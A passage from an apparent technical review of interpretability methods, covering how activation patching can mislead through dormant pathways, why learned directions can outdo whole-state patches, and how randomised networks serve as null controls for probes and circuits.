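A patch along one direction can change a model's answer through a hidden pathway, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues built. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described the resulting illusion, in which a successful patch seems to reveal where the model normally stores information. Their illustration is a network with three hidden units. One version of it has, for an input *x*,

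*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The network ordinarily uses only *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ carries the same information but has no connection to the output, and *h*₂ has a connection but is always zero, or dormant. Now patch the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ with its value from another input, *x*′. This adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to both units:

output = 2 × (*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′.

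The patch has exactly the same effect as patching *h*₃, although it leaves *h*₃ unchanged. The disconnected unit supplies the information, and the dormant unit passes it to the output. A random direction of the same length would usually have less effect, so the patch could easily beat its decoys.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch only what remains. In the example, this leaves *h*₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If most of the effect had survived, that would be evidence against an illusion. The second is to compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts. In the example, they vary along *h*₁ but not *h*₂.

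Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, disagreeing about what counts as an illusion. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied variance in circuit discovery.) Almost any direction that researchers find in a large network will have some part that does not affect the output, so finding such a part proves little. It is more informative to measure how much of the effect depends on that part.

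### Learned directions that do more than the whole state

Later work makes the argument about methods that learn which direction to patch, such as distributed alignment search, rather than about single examples. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues reported that interventions with a learned linear map could score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the map itself may partly learn the task.

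Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a related puzzle. Patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire state that contains it. Their explanation starts from a simple approximation. If a researcher splits the state into a direction and everything perpendicular to it, then for small changes

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the direction + effect of the rest.

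Patching one direction can therefore move the output further than patching the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the model's verdict on a film review 3.0 times as far as patching the whole state. The rest of the state must have moved the verdict back by roughly twice the effect of patching the whole state.

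The training objective appears to cause most of this excess. The usual objective keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the desired answer, even after the effect is larger than that of patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, its effect in the last state fell to about that level across fourteen models. With the usual objective, learned directions also had larger effects than the whole state at most places inside the networks, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

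Whole-state patching is a useful control for learned directions because it involves no training, so optimizing the objective cannot inflate its effect. Random directions do not control for this inflation, because a learned direction with an inflated effect beats them more easily.

However, this control would not catch the original illusion. In the three-unit network, patching all the units also changes the output from *x* to *x*′, so patching the misleading direction has the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching everything perpendicular to that direction leaves the output at *x*, because the changes to *h*₂ and *h*₃ cancel. A researcher could easily conclude that this confirms the direction carries all the information. Comparing a direction with the whole state can expose an exaggerated effect, but a normal-sized effect may still come through a dormant pathway.

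### Two circuits that explain the same behaviour

Even an intervention that follows the network's ordinary pathways may not single out one mechanism. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1.

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A circuit containing only *A* and a circuit containing only *B* each reproduce the network perfectly, and both beat an empty circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, since they are equally small and play identical roles.

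Intervening on single nodes resolves the question. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes the other small circuit in the same way, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result correctly. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is much harder in a large network, where the backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs.

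### Randomised networks as controls

A decoy component tests a claim about one part of a trained network, but not whether the method behind the claim would also find something in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

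The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on networks that lack the mechanism:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and calculate a statistic *T*<sub>obs</sub> that measures how well the resulting explanation fits. This could be the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) or how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour.
2. Create *B* null networks with the same architecture, for example by drawing all the weights at random.
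3. Apply the same method to each null network, including any search for components, and calculate *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T<sub>B</sub>*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of null networks with *T<sub>b</sub>* ≥ *T*<sub>obs</sub>) / (*B* + 1).

The formula is the same as for a target ranked among decoys, but each unit is now an entire network.

The researchers tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies.

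Trained layers can beat random layers even when both carry information about a word's part of speech. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and much of that clue survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much training has added.

Researchers can choose null networks that keep more of the trained one. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. With random blocks, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, where the trained model did clearly better. This is evidence that the trained blocks contribute something beyond the embeddings, which a comparison with a fully random network could not have shown.

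Other options include reinitialising a single block, shuffling labels or using a partly trained version of the network. Random rotations of the activations take especially little compute, and they can reveal that a score does not depend on the claim being tested. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports such a case for a common measure of similarity between two networks' activations. Randomly rotating the proposed mapping between the networks destroyed the correspondence but left the score unchanged. The rotated mappings failed a different test, which checked whether interventions in one network had the predicted effects in the other.

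### How the two null hypotheses differ

Decoy components test the null hypothesis that the target has no more effect than comparable parts of the same trained network. Randomised networks test the null hypothesis that the method finds no better explanation in the trained network than in networks without the learned mechanism. A result can reject either hypothesis without rejecting the other.

Huang's procedure needs only a stable ranking of the heads, so it could plausibly beat its decoys in a random network. The p-value of 0.001 therefore need not reflect anything GPT-2 small learned. Conversely, a probe might do far better on a trained network than on random ones because the relevant information is spread through the whole trained network, in which case the component the researcher singled out could be no better than its neighbours.

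The randomised-network test has a firmer basis for its p-value, because the researcher draws the null networks from a known distribution. But full randomisation is often a weak test for ablations. A random network performs most tasks at chance, so ablating part of it can lower performance very little. Ablating almost any important component of a trained network would lower performance more, whether the component was important for one task or for all of them.

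Partly trained networks can be more demanding controls. Li and Subramani measured circuits throughout the training of OLMo-2-1B and found that the overlap between circuits for examples of the same task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training. A stable circuit can therefore appear well before a network can perform the task that the circuit is supposed to explain.
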